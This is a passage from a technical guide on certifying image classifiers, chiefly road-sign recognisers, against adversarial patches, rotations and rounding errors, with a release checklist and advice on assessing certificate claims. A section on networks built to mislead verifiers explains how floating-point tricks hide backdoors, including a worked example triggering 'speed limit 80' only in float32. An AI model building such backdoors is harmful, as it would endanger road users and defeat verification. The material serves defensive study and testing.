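A patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 strips of width s. For a 5-pixel patch and 4-pixel strips, that is 8 of the 32 strips on a road-sign crop. Each vote the attacker moves from the winner to a rival cuts the lead by two, so a lead of 16 guarantees the answer (17 if a tie would go to the rival). If "stop" wins 26 votes to 6, no patch of that size can change the result. The program tries every strip, so the certificate has no chance of error, unlike one from random noise.

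However, a thin strip often shows too little to identify an object. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of images against a 42×42-pixel patch, and their classifier labelled 44.6% of unaltered images correctly.

PatchGuard uses a network in which each local feature depends on only a small area of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. It then removes features with suspiciously strong evidence for a class. An attacker can create either large feature values, which PatchGuard removes, or small ones, which have little effect. But the guarantee depends heavily on the assumed patch size. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) notes that PatchGuard offers no robustness against patches even slightly larger than it was designed for.

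### Covering the patch twice

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, took a different route that works with any classifier. They hide parts of the image with square masks, large and numerous enough that at least one mask completely covers any allowed patch:

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the result. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every mask in the set to it as a second mask.
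3. If all the two-mask answers match the dissenting answer, return it.
4. If no dissenting answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

For a 32-pixel-wide crop, a 5-pixel-wide patch and six mask positions per side, the masks move in steps of (32 − 5 + 1)/6, rounded up to 5 pixels. Each mask must be 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 pixels wide so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. The masks start at columns 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23, and at the same rows, which makes 36 masks. There are therefore 36 versions of the crop with one mask and 630 with a pair of masks, or 666 in total.

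The crop is certified if the classifier labels all 666 versions correctly. This is enough because, if an attacker adds a patch, some mask hides it completely, so at least one first-round answer is correct and the answers cannot be unanimously wrong. A wrong minority answer fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct class. If the correct answer is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch passes the second round, and the program returns the correct class instead of the wrong majority answer.

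The next table gives certified accuracy followed by ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, for one square patch anywhere in the image. The figures for the two older methods come from Xiang and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | 1% of pixels | 2% of pixels | 3% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips (2020) | 17.7% / 44.4% | 14.0% / 44.4% | 11.2% / 44.4% |
| PatchGuard (2020) | 32.3% / 55.1% | 26.0% / 54.6% | 19.7% / 54.1% |
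| PatchCleanser (2021) | 66.4% / 84.1% | 62.1% / 83.9% | 59.0% / 83.8% |
| CertMask (2025), as reported | 77.6% / 84.1% | 75.5% / 84.5% | 74.0% / 84.5% |

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figures, but there is good reason to doubt that these are certified accuracies. The method uses one round of masks, arranged so that six different masks each cover any given patch. If the classifier's predictions on the masked images disagree, the program returns a class that appears exactly six times, or the majority class if there is none. The paper's theorems prove that enough masks cover the patch, but not that the returned class is correct. An attacker might leave a seventh prediction correct and change all the others to "toaster". No class would then appear exactly six times, so the program would return "toaster". PatchCleanser uses a second round of masks to prevent this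 kind of manipulation.

CertMask may not save computation either. By its formula, a 2% patch on a 224×224 image requires 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser, with its usual 36 masks, needs at most 666 different masked images.

A safer recent figure is 64.9% for a 2% patch, which Lyu and colleagues quote for an earlier defence. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes that defence, which kept PatchCleanser's procedure and improved the classifier's training.

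A guarantee against one square patch does not extend to other stickers. On 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, 49.8% against every rectangle of the same area, and 45.8% against two such squares. The stop sign from 2018 carried several stickers, so a certificate for a single small patch would not have covered it.

### Patches on road signs

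Road signs are harder to certify against patches than most photographs because the detail that distinguishes one sign from another is small and central. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 German sign images with the same proportions as the example above. With the defence, a normally trained ResNet-50 classified 96.1% of unaltered images correctly, but its certified accuracy was only 4.8%. For a smaller network, masks at the border produced error rates of about 3%, while the four central masks produced rates of 50–59%. None of the 651 speed-limit images was certified, since 30, 50 and 80 signs look alike once a mask hides the digits.

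Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images with two masks, choosing central masks more often. This raised ResNet-50's certified accuracy to 60.0% and lowered its ordinary accuracy to 93.7%. The gain in certified accuracy is large, but it may not extend to speed-limit signs, which make up a third of the test images. The overall figure could reach 60% even if no speed-limit signs were certified, and the paper gives no separate result for them after the new training. A manufacturer should therefore ask for certified accuracy by class.

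PatchCleanser's certificate starts from an unaltered image with a known label, but a car may receive a crop that already carries a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that if a patch changes the underlying classifier's prediction on a certified image, the older masking methods can't certify the patched version. Their method can, by testing combinations of up to four masks. It reached 35.1% certified accuracy on such images for a 16-pixel-wide patch on ImageNet. With 36 masks, the method would need 7,806 network runs even for an unpatched crop.

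A car that can safely ignore a sign could use a weaker guarantee, which requires only that the program either answers correctly or raises an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a detector that certifies almost all the images it classifies correctly. An attacker can still trigger the alarm, so this guarantee protects against false signs better than against hidden ones.

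### Rotations and the gaps between pixels

Small rotations cause errors even without an attacker. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) shows a network that mistakes a rotated milk can for a cocktail shaker. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), accuracy fell steadily as the rotation angle increased from 0° to 20°, and a design that helped with shifted images did little for rotated ones.

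A rotation certificate covers every version of an image turned by an angle within a stated range. Only the angle varies, rather than each of the 3,072 pixel values in a 32×32 colour image, but testing many angles does not prove that the classifier is correct at the angles between them. Rotated pixels rarely line up with the original grid, so software usually computes each new value by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest original values. The weights change with the angle, so a verifier has to bound how much each value can change between tested angles.

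For the road-sign crop, we can roughly limit how fast pixel values change with the rotation angle θ. As θ changes, the point where the software reads a value moves by at most 31 pixels per radian, counting horizontal and vertical movement together. Neighbouring values differ by at most 1, so no value changes faster than 31 per radian, or 0.54 per degree. Every value therefore changes by at most 2/255 within 0.0145° of a tested angle. If a verifier proves that the classifier gives the same answer for all changes of up to 2/255 around each of 345 evenly spaced rotations, that answer holds for every angle from −5° to 5°. With a Lipschitz network, this check could be done in 345 runs.

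Splitting the range this finely ignores the fact that all the pixels move together. DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), uses that fact:

1. Sample some angles and compute the rotated pixel values.
2. For each pixel, fit one line below and one above its value as a function of the angle.
3. Use a Lipschitz constant to limit how far the true value could cross each line between samples, and move the line by that amount.
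4. Give the lines to a verifier that uses bound propagation.

Step 3 makes the result sound. The lines preserve the link between pixels, which separate intervals would lose. The method can handle several transformations at once by adding a parameter for each.

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) improved both the lines and the Lipschitz step and moved the computation to graphics processors. The team's open-source tool, Super-DeepG, handles rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and is faster and more precise than earlier tools. The team works at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, which suggests industry has a practical interest in these proofs.

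### Adding noise to the angle or the brightness

*TSS* (2020) extends randomized smoothing to transformations by adding random noise to their parameters. For brightness, the program makes each noisy copy by adding the same random number to all 3,072 values in the image. If the noise has σ = 0.2 and the winner's share is at least 98.9%, the smoothing theorem guarantees that the answer will not change for brightness shifts of up to 0.46 (0.2 × 2.29). A shift of 0.46 in every value has an ℓ2 size of about 25, which is much larger than any radius in the previous section.

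The theorem applies directly because brightness changes add up. Brightening an image by 0.1 and then by 0.05 is the same as brightening it by 0.15, unless some pixel values reach the end of the scale. Rotations don't add up in this way, because each one interpolates again and blurs the image a little more. For rotation and scaling, TSS samples many parameter values, bounds the pixel distance from any value in between to the nearest sample, and uses smoothing to cover that distance. On ImageNet it certified 30.4% of images for every rotation up to 30° in either direction. That share is low, but the range of angles was much wider than earlier methods could handle on full-size photographs.

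These proofs concern a formula applied to a stored image. A camera pointed at a tilted sign takes a new image, whereas the formula interpolates the pixels of an old one, and a sign that leans backwards also changes shape in the image. Sunlight rarely brightens every pixel equally, and a tree may shade half the sign. An engineer can allow for some of these differences by adding a small ℓ∞ budget to the transformation, but only measurements from the real camera can show whether that budget is large enough.

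### Certificates inside an image generator

Snow, dirt and faded paint have no simple formula with one or two parameters. A generative model offers a substitute. It turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image g(z), and small changes to z usually produce realistic changes to the image. A latent-space certificate proves that

f(g(z′)) = f(g(z)) for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ R.

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed such certificates by adding Gaussian noise to the code z and counting how often the classifier chose each class. They compared ordinary classifiers with "concept bottleneck" models, which first predict readable attributes and then choose a class from them. The tests used generated images of birds and of ten everyday classes, with 200 images per test and 1,000 noisy codes per image. The ordinary classifier generally had larger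 certified radii on birds. On the ten-class images, both classifiers were 100% accurate at every noise level tested.

This perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the test included only images on which both classifiers agreed and used their shared answer as the correct label. The certified radius is also small. Even a unanimous vote at the highest noise level tested, σ = 0.3, can certify a radius of only about 0.75. If a generator's input codes each consist of 100 random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, two typical codes are about 14 apart.

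They also certified changes to attributes, such as a bird's colour, by randomly switching attributes inside the generator. The resulting guarantee is easier to understand, for example that switching any two attributes cannot change the answer. But what the generator produces for an attribute may not match what a person means by the word.

The radius R is meaningful only for a specific generator. If a second generator produces the same images with g′(z) = g(z/2), every certified radius doubles, although neither the images nor the classifier has changed. A generator trained only on dry roads may be unable to produce snow at any z, in which case the certificate would not cover snow. As with a pixel budget, R must be small enough that no allowed step in z turns a "30" into an "80".

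Zhang and colleagues warn that their results may differ for real images that the generator can't reproduce. To use such a certificate in a car, an engineer would have to find a latent code for each camera image and account for the difference between the image and its reconstruction. Latent certificates seem useful for comparing classifiers under controlled changes, but they are weak evidence of robustness to weather on real roads.

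### What only tests can cover

No certificate can cover an attacker who may change the whole image, because that attacker can replace a stop sign with a speed-limit sign. If a country introduces a sign outside the classifier's 43 classes, every answer the classifier can give is wrong, however stable it is. Engineers also cannot write a perturbation set for conditions that nobody has thought of.

Corruption benchmarks test classifiers under some foreseeable conditions. The best known is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 simulated corruptions, including snow, frost, fog, blur and noise, at five strengths each. The tester reports the error rate for each corruption and the average. A good score supports a claim about average accuracy under these simulations. It does not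 guarantee accuracy on the worst-case snow pattern, and simulated fog may differ from real fog.

Even ordinary new photographs can lower accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. Certified accuracy measured on an old test set could also drop on a new one, even though every proof remains valid.

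Field data come closest to the real conditions. If the road-sign classifier reads 3,000 independently chosen signs without an error, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on such signs is below 0.1%. The upper limit on the error rate after n signs without an error is about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million requires about three million signs without an error.

This limit holds only if the images are independent. If the 3,000 images are 30 video frames each of 100 signs, the safe limit on the error rate is nearer 3% than 0.1%. Rare conditions need their own samples. If only 60 of 3,000 separate signs were in snow, an error-free test supports a limit of only about 5% on the error rate in snow.

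With conformal prediction, a classifier returns a set of classes, such as "30 or 80", with a statistical guarantee that the set will contain the true class in, say, 95% of cases. The method uses separate calibration images to determine how large the sets must be, and the guarantee also assumes that new images resemble those images. In *CP²* (2025), an ordinary network's sets became too large to be informative when the test images were rotated. Turning each image to a standard orientation before classification largely restored the results without retraining, but this works only for changes the engineer has anticipated.

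## From the verified model to the running system

A certificate covers a mathematical function. Even a correct proof may not apply to the system running in a car if that system computes something different from the function, for example because the chip rounds its sums or because other software resizes the image first.

The verified network can differ from the deployed one as soon as someone converts a file. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to an exchange format such as ONNX, and give that file to the verifier. George, Cruden and colleagues point out in *TorchLean* (2026) that an exporter may record only the operations that ran on one example input, and that versions of a format can define the same operation differently. If the exported network treats the edges of the image differently from the network in the car, the verifier's proof applies only to the exported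 network.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Most verifiers treat a network's weights and sums as exact real numbers. Chips usually store them as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, so it can store 2^24 (16,777,216) but not 2^24 + 1. Suppose a chip computes

2^24 + 1 − 2^24

from left to right in float32. It rounds the first sum back to 2^24 and returns 0, although the exact answer is 1. The 64-bit format, float64, gives 1, and so does float32 if the chip subtracts before adding the 1.

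Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on how the software divides the work. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that this order can change with the number of inputs the chip processes together. A car's classifier could therefore give the same road-sign crop slightly different scores depending on whether it processes the crop alone or with four others. A driver update can also change the scores, even if the program stays the same. Software libraries offer deterministic modes, but PyTorch guarantees its mode only within a single release on a single platform, and fixing the order can slow matrix multiplication by about 20%.

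Rounding can even reverse the order of two values. The function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a ReLU, rises with x in exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that its float32 value falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

### False certificates for ordinary networks

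Errors this small matter only when a margin is close to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases in MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a mixed-integer solver:

1. Take an image that the verifier certifies and dim it until the verifier only just certifies it.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed alteration that brings the margin closest to zero.
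3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 per value until rounding pushes the margin below zero.

They tried this on 64 MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with five PyTorch implementations of convolution. They found a false certificate in 82 of the 320 cases, meaning that the running network misclassified an altered image after the verifier had ruled this out. One implementation, which uses a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

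The result doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are false, because Jia and Rinard chose images at the limit of what the verifier could prove. CROWN, whose looser bounds leave some room for error, certified none of the dimmed MNIST images.

Murray tested whether Lipschitz certificates are conservative enough to remain valid despite rounding. On three normally trained networks, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, false certificates were found only at ℓ2 budgets between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard budgets of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, an attack restricted to ordinary 8-bit images found none among the test images. The attack may have missed some, but rounding seems a minor risk for a network that nobody has tampered with.

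Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier verification competitions allowed a counterexample to break the stated limits slightly, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another refuted it with an image just outside the perturbation set. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the altered image to lie exactly inside the set and ran it through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes exported networks. If the output missed the required result by at most 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise a rival's proof. They acknowledge that other software might still give a different answer for a borderline image.

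### Networks built to mislead a verifier

The risk is greater when somebody else supplies the network. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network built around a neuron that computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2^54. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1. A solver that adds in another order can lose the 1 to rounding and get 0, which hides half of the network's behaviour. MIPVerify missed the adversarial examples in all 8,500 combinations of settings, with each of three solvers.

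Zombori and colleagues then used this network to add a backdoor, a hidden function that an attacker can trigger, to an MNIST classifier. The backdoor switches on when the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, which doesn't happen in any image in the data set. The verifier gives the same results for the classifier with and without the backdoor. Weights as large as 2^54 look suspicious, but an attacker can replace them with smaller weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. Very small changes to the weights defeat this attack, probably because the large weights no longer cancel exactly. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

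The chip a network runs on can also trigger a backdoor. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) summarises such an attack, which the same research group presented at the ICML conference in 2025. The group's networks detect the number format or the order of addition and misbehave only in some environments.

For example, a supplier could include a value s = 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 1 in float64 and 0 in float32, and a value t between 0 and 1 that reaches 1 when a certain mark appears on the sign. Then ReLU(t − s) is always 0 in float64 but equals t in float32. If the supplier adds a large multiple of this term to the score for "speed limit 80", a verifier that uses float64 finds nothing wrong, but a car's classifier running in float32 outputs "speed limit 80" whenever the mark appears.

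Some verifiers round their lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so their intervals always contain the exact result, but this doesn't solve the problem. Szász gives an example with the numbers 1, 1 and 2^53, whose exact sum is 2^53 + 2.

| Order of addition | Result in float64 | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | Exactly 2^53 + 2 |

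Both intervals contain the exact sum, but if the verifier adds in the order of the bottom row and the chip in the order of the top row, the chip's result lies outside the verifier's interval. A verifier can therefore be sound for exact arithmetic but unsound for the deployed network. Szász reports that the group has built two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for changes in the order of addition, and that only these correctly bound the backdoored networks. The work was still unpublished in February 2026.

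Murray produced false certificates with a simpler change, adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in float32 it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network remained 98.33% accurate, and a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. An attack refuted 24 of those certificates using ordinary 8-bit images within the standard budget. Similar changes led to 204 refuted certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of all CIFAR-10 certificates.

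A manufacturer that trains its own network has less to fear from these attacks than one that buys or downloads a network.

### Adding rounding to the certificate

Rounding can move a network's output by a fixed amount however close two images are, so no Lipschitz constant describes the rounded network. Murray keeps the constant L of the exact margin and bounds the rounding errors separately. An image passes if

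margin > L × ε + E₁ + E₂.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin for the original image, and E₂ bounds it for every altered version. The proof needs both because it starts from the margin the chip computes for the original image and has to end with the margin the chip would compute for an altered version.

The road-sign crop in an earlier example had a margin of 0.8. With a budget ε of 0.43 and L = √2 for the margin, L × ε is 0.61, so the crop keeps its certificate if the two rounding terms add up to less than 0.19.

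Murray computes the error limits layer by layer:

error after the layer = α × error before the layer + β.

Here α is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm, and β covers the new rounding errors, which grow with the number and size of the values the layer adds up. The limits hold for any order of addition. The next table gives certified accuracy for the three normally trained networks.

| Data set and ℓ2 budget | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for float32 rounding | With extra measurements |
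|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 to measure how far the float32 values actually drift. A manufacturer could do the same before release. Each certificate took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. On the altered networks, the method certified nothing at the standard budgets.

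Murray attributes the loss on CIFAR-10 to the input being large relative to the budget. A network with the same architecture lost only about one point on handwritten characters. The CIFAR-10 result is worrying for road signs, because a road-sign crop has as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

Murray's method certified nothing in float16, a 16-bit format, even though many chips use such short formats to save time. It also handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and its theory doesn't yet cover hardware-specific operations.

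### From the camera to the crop

The specification for the road-sign classifier covers changes of up to 2/255 per value in the stored 32×32 crop. To extend the certificate to an earlier stage, an engineer has to show that every change allowed at that stage produces a crop within the certified set.

**Rescaling.** For many networks, the software first subtracts an average from each pixel value and divides the result by a standard deviation, such as 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 makes every change four times as large. If the engineer sets the verifier's budget to 2/255 for the rescaled values, the proof covers changes of only up to half a grey level in the stored crop. The engineer then has to recompute the certificate with the rescaling step inside the verified function.

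**Camera processing.** A camera adjusts exposure, contrast and colour before it stores an image, so a certificate for the stored crop does not cover a stated change in the light that reaches the sensor. If the camera brightens dark areas fourfold, one level of sensor noise there becomes four levels in the crop. With automatic exposure, a lamp at the edge of the scene can change every pixel. A guarantee about light must therefore be stated separately and include the camera's processing.

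**Resizing.** Suppose the software shrinks a 64×64 crop to 32×32 by averaging blocks of four pixels. If no original value changes by more than 2/255, no average does either, so the ℓ∞ certificate carries over to the larger crop. An ℓ2 radius doubles, from 0.43 to 0.86, because averaging four values at least halves the ℓ2 size of any change. Bicubic resizing can increase the largest change to a pixel because it gives some pixels negative weights. At a point halfway between pixels, one common version can turn a change of 2/255 into one of 3.1/255, so the engineer has to certify the model against larger changes.

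**Compression.** JPEG compression rounds the numbers that describe each 8×8 block of pixels. At a common setting, it rounds average brightness in steps of two grey levels, so a tiny change before compression can shift all 64 pixels by two levels. Rounding in the other numbers can add to that. The certificate holds for the decompressed crop, but the 2/255 budget is based on a measurement of how much compression changes the pixel values. A new compression setting therefore requires a new measurement and perhaps a new budget.

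**Cropping by a detector.** A change anywhere in the camera image can make the detector choose a slightly different crop. Moving the crop by one pixel usually changes many values by far more than 2/255, so the guarantee must be extended to cover several crops. If the detector can move its box by at most one pixel horizontally and vertically, there are nine possible crops, and if it can move the box by up to two pixels, there are 25. A verifier has to certify the same answer for all of them. If the box can also change size, the engineer needs a certificate for scaling too.

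Suppose the car reports a sign when at least three of five frames agree. If three of the five crops have certificates for "speed limit 30", the car's report is certified too, because no change within the budget can alter it. A car that acts on a single frame does not get this protection. With smoothing, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of error, so the chance that at least one of the three is wrong is up to 0.3%.

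### After quantisation or an update

Many manufacturers quantise a network before release, which means rounding its weights, and usually its internal values, to a small set of levels such as 8-bit whole numbers. The quantised network is a different function, so the engineer has to recompute the certificates. If quantisation moves each weight by up to 0.005, a neuron that takes a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs between 0 and 1 could be off by up to 15.4. Most of these errors usually cancel, but a proof has to allow for the case where they don't.

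Quantisation can also remove the rounding problem. Adding whole numbers is exact unless a sum exceeds the largest number the chip can store, so the order of addition no longer matters. Jia and Rinard describe a version that works on floating-point chips. If every weight is a multiple of one step and every internal value is a multiple of another, every correct sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. The chip can then recover the exact value by rounding each sum to the nearest multiple, as long as that product is more than twice the largest possible rounding error. The verifier must then model the quantised network, including any rounding between layers. The binarised traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition showed that exact arithmetic doesn't make a network robust.

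Retraining or fine-tuning also produces a new function. The manufacturer can run the verifier again on a test set, but sometimes an old proof is still enough. The toy network from the section on verifiers has a margin of at least 0.05 throughout its perturbation set. If an engineer can prove that an update lowers the margin by less than 0.05 everywhere in that set, the old certificate still holds. Murray mentions tools that bound the difference between a network and its quantised version, although these tools assume exact arithmetic. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) cites further work on verifying a changed network incrementally.

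A new driver, compiler or chip doesn't change the weights but may change the rounding. A certificate that allows for every order of addition remains valid if the number format and the basic operations stay the same. Otherwise, the engineer can try to show that the old and new programs return identical bits. Yang and colleagues built a checker that can prove this for some compiled graphics-processor programs without running them. *TAO* (2025) describes a more lenient test, which accepts a result if the output of every operation is within a set error limit. This test can help find faults, but a certificate would still have to allow for errors up to that limit.

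### Verified certifiers, proof logs and fixed-point arithmetic

The verifier is also a program and can have bugs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found several in the public code for GloRo networks. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling them in the next, which barely affects its true Lipschitz constants. The code then computed constants that were far too small and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Another bug made the code certify any image whose scores were all equal.

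They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check that a program meets a formal specification. It calculates with exact fractions, so the certifier makes no rounding errors. But its proof assumes that the classifier also uses exact arithmetic, and Murray's false certificates came from this certifier. Exact fractions are also slow. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours, while Murray's newer certifier needs about 20 seconds for the whole network. A computer has checked the theory behind the newer certifier, but not its Python code.

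When a verifier writes its proof to a log, users have to trust only the simple program that checks the log. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a log as a tree of case splits. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction.

The proof for the toy network needs only two branches. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.15, so a counterexample would need 2x₂ ≤ 0.15. The perturbation set requires x₂ ≥ 0.1, which is the same as −x₂ ≤ −0.1. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives 0 ≤ −0.05, which is impossible, so the multipliers for this branch are 1 and 2. If x₁ ≤ x₂, a counterexample would need x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.15. Adding −x₁ ≤ −0.3 and −x₂ ≤ −0.1 gives 0 ≤ −0.25, which is also impossible.

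The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel, and that the number left on the right is below zero. These are the conditions in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025). *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as fractions so that the check is exact. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), logs can use a lot of memory, and verifiers must switch off some optimisations to produce them.

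Even a valid log proves a statement only about exact arithmetic and the file that the verifier received. To reduce the risk of a mismatch between the verified network and the running one, George and colleagues use one description of the network both to run it and to check certificates from other tools. They do this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, but the code that runs on graphics processors remains unverified.

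Verifying the car's actual code would close these gaps, but current tools are far from able to do it. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs containing parts of neural networks or whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%.

Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small step, seems more practical. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) first proves that a system steered by a neural network stays safe as long as the network's errors remain below a limit. Software then generates fixed-point code that keeps the errors below that limit. The case studies come from cars and aircraft but do not involve image classifiers. For a road-sign classifier, whole-number arithmetic with a proof log is probably the strongest option, provided a verifier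 can handle the full-size quantised network.

### A release checklist

The manufacturer should run these checks on the exact version that goes into the car.

| Check | Symptom of a failure |
|---|---|
| Compare the scores from the original network, the exported file and the car's program on the same crops | Scores differ by much more than rounding can explain |
| Verify again with the rescaling step inside the function | Certified radii shrink by a constant factor, such as four |
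| Classify each crop alone and in a batch, on the car's chip | Some crops with small margins change class |
| Change all weights very slightly | Scores or accuracy change sharply, which suggests huge weights or biases that cancel |
| Measure how resizing and compression alter the stored values | Some values move by more than two grey levels |
| Move the detector's box by one pixel | Certified crops change class |
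| Compare the digital fingerprint of the network file with the one recorded alongside the certificates | The fingerprints differ, so someone has changed the network since certification |
| Check the proof log with a separate program | The checker rejects a step |
| Attack certified crops within the budget, using the car's own program | Any attack succeeds |

If an attack succeeds on a certified crop, the engineer can run the altered crop through the verified network file in exact arithmetic. If the output is wrong, the verifier or its settings are at fault. Otherwise, the error comes from the export, the preprocessing or the chip's rounding.

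## Checking a reported certificate

A supplier may summarize all its certificates in one line, such as "62% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255". An assessor who receives that line for a road-sign classifier has to find out what the supplier counted and then check the count.

### What must come with the figure

| Detail | Why the assessor needs it |
|---|---|
| Norm | Under ℓ∞, every value in the crop may change by two grey levels. Under ℓ2, only four values may change by one level each, or one value by two levels. |
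| Pixel scale | On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 2/255 is two grey levels. On a scale from −1 to 1, it is one. |
| Test images | The figure applies only to images from the same source. The supplier should state how many it used, how it chose them and how many it removed. |
| Abstentions and timeouts | Leaving them out of the total raises the percentage. |
| Method | A weak verifier may certify far fewer images than a strong one on the same network. |
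| Error rate | It is zero for a deterministic proof and usually 0.1% per image for randomized smoothing. |
| Software version | A bug in one version of a verifier can make the figure worthless. |

The 255 in the claim does not settle the norm. Cohen and colleagues, for example, write an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 as 127/255.

The choice of denominator can matter as much as the budget. Suppose the program abstains on 120 of 1,000 crops and correctly certifies 546 of the other 880. The supplier could divide 546 by 880 and report 62%, but the certified accuracy is 54.6%, because an abstention counts as a failure. Dividing by the number of correctly classified crops also inflates the result. If the classifier gets 960 of the 1,000 crops right and the verifier certifies 595 of those, the supplier could again report 62%, although the certified accuracy is 59.5%.

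*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) shows how much a certified figure depends on the verifier. On one small network at ε = 0.1, a verifier based on linear programming certified 12.31% of images. Two verifiers that use tighter approximations certified 52.31% and 86.15%, although the network was no more robust. The tightest verifier took about five and a half hours per image, while the one that reached 52.31% took 19 seconds, so a low figure may only mean that the supplier chose a fast verifier.

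### Proofs, probabilities and averages

The word "certified" can refer to three quite different guarantees.

| Guarantee | What it states | What can make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic proof | No allowed change alters the answer for this image. | A faulty verifier or rounding errors |
| High-probability certificate | For any given image, the program issues a false certificate with a probability of at most 0.1%. | A faulty program or unlucky noise |
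| Average guarantee | Over many future images, the program approves an answer that an attack has changed at most, say, 5% of the time. | A faulty program, unlucky noise, unusual images or a poor calibration set |

Randomized smoothing gives certificates that hold with high probability. Mangal and colleagues note that a public leaderboard for certified defences usually requires at least 99.9% confidence. The permitted 0.1% error rate applies to all the images a program tries to certify, so the share of issued certificates that are false can be higher. If a program tries 10,000 images and certifies 100, an average of ten false certificates would be within the error rate, and a tenth of its certificates would be wrong.

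Deterministic proofs and high-probability certificates hold even for an image an attacker has picked, unlike an average guarantee such as the one RRISE gives.

### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, offer an average guarantee as a cheap substitute for smoothing. A simple test, the proxy, decides whether to approve each answer:

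1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images from the same source as the future ones, none of them used in training.
2. Run ordinary smoothing on each and note which images it fails to certify. Only these can count as false approvals.
3. Add noise to each image once, and find the lowest score threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the uncertified images.
4. In use, choose the class by a vote over 50 noisy copies. Then add fresh noise once more and approve the answer if the network's score for that class is above the threshold.

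The guarantee limits the average share of future images for which the proxy approves an answer that an attack has changed. The limit α is usually 5%. Because an attacker can also make approval more likely, the calibration in step 3 has to meet a stricter limit:

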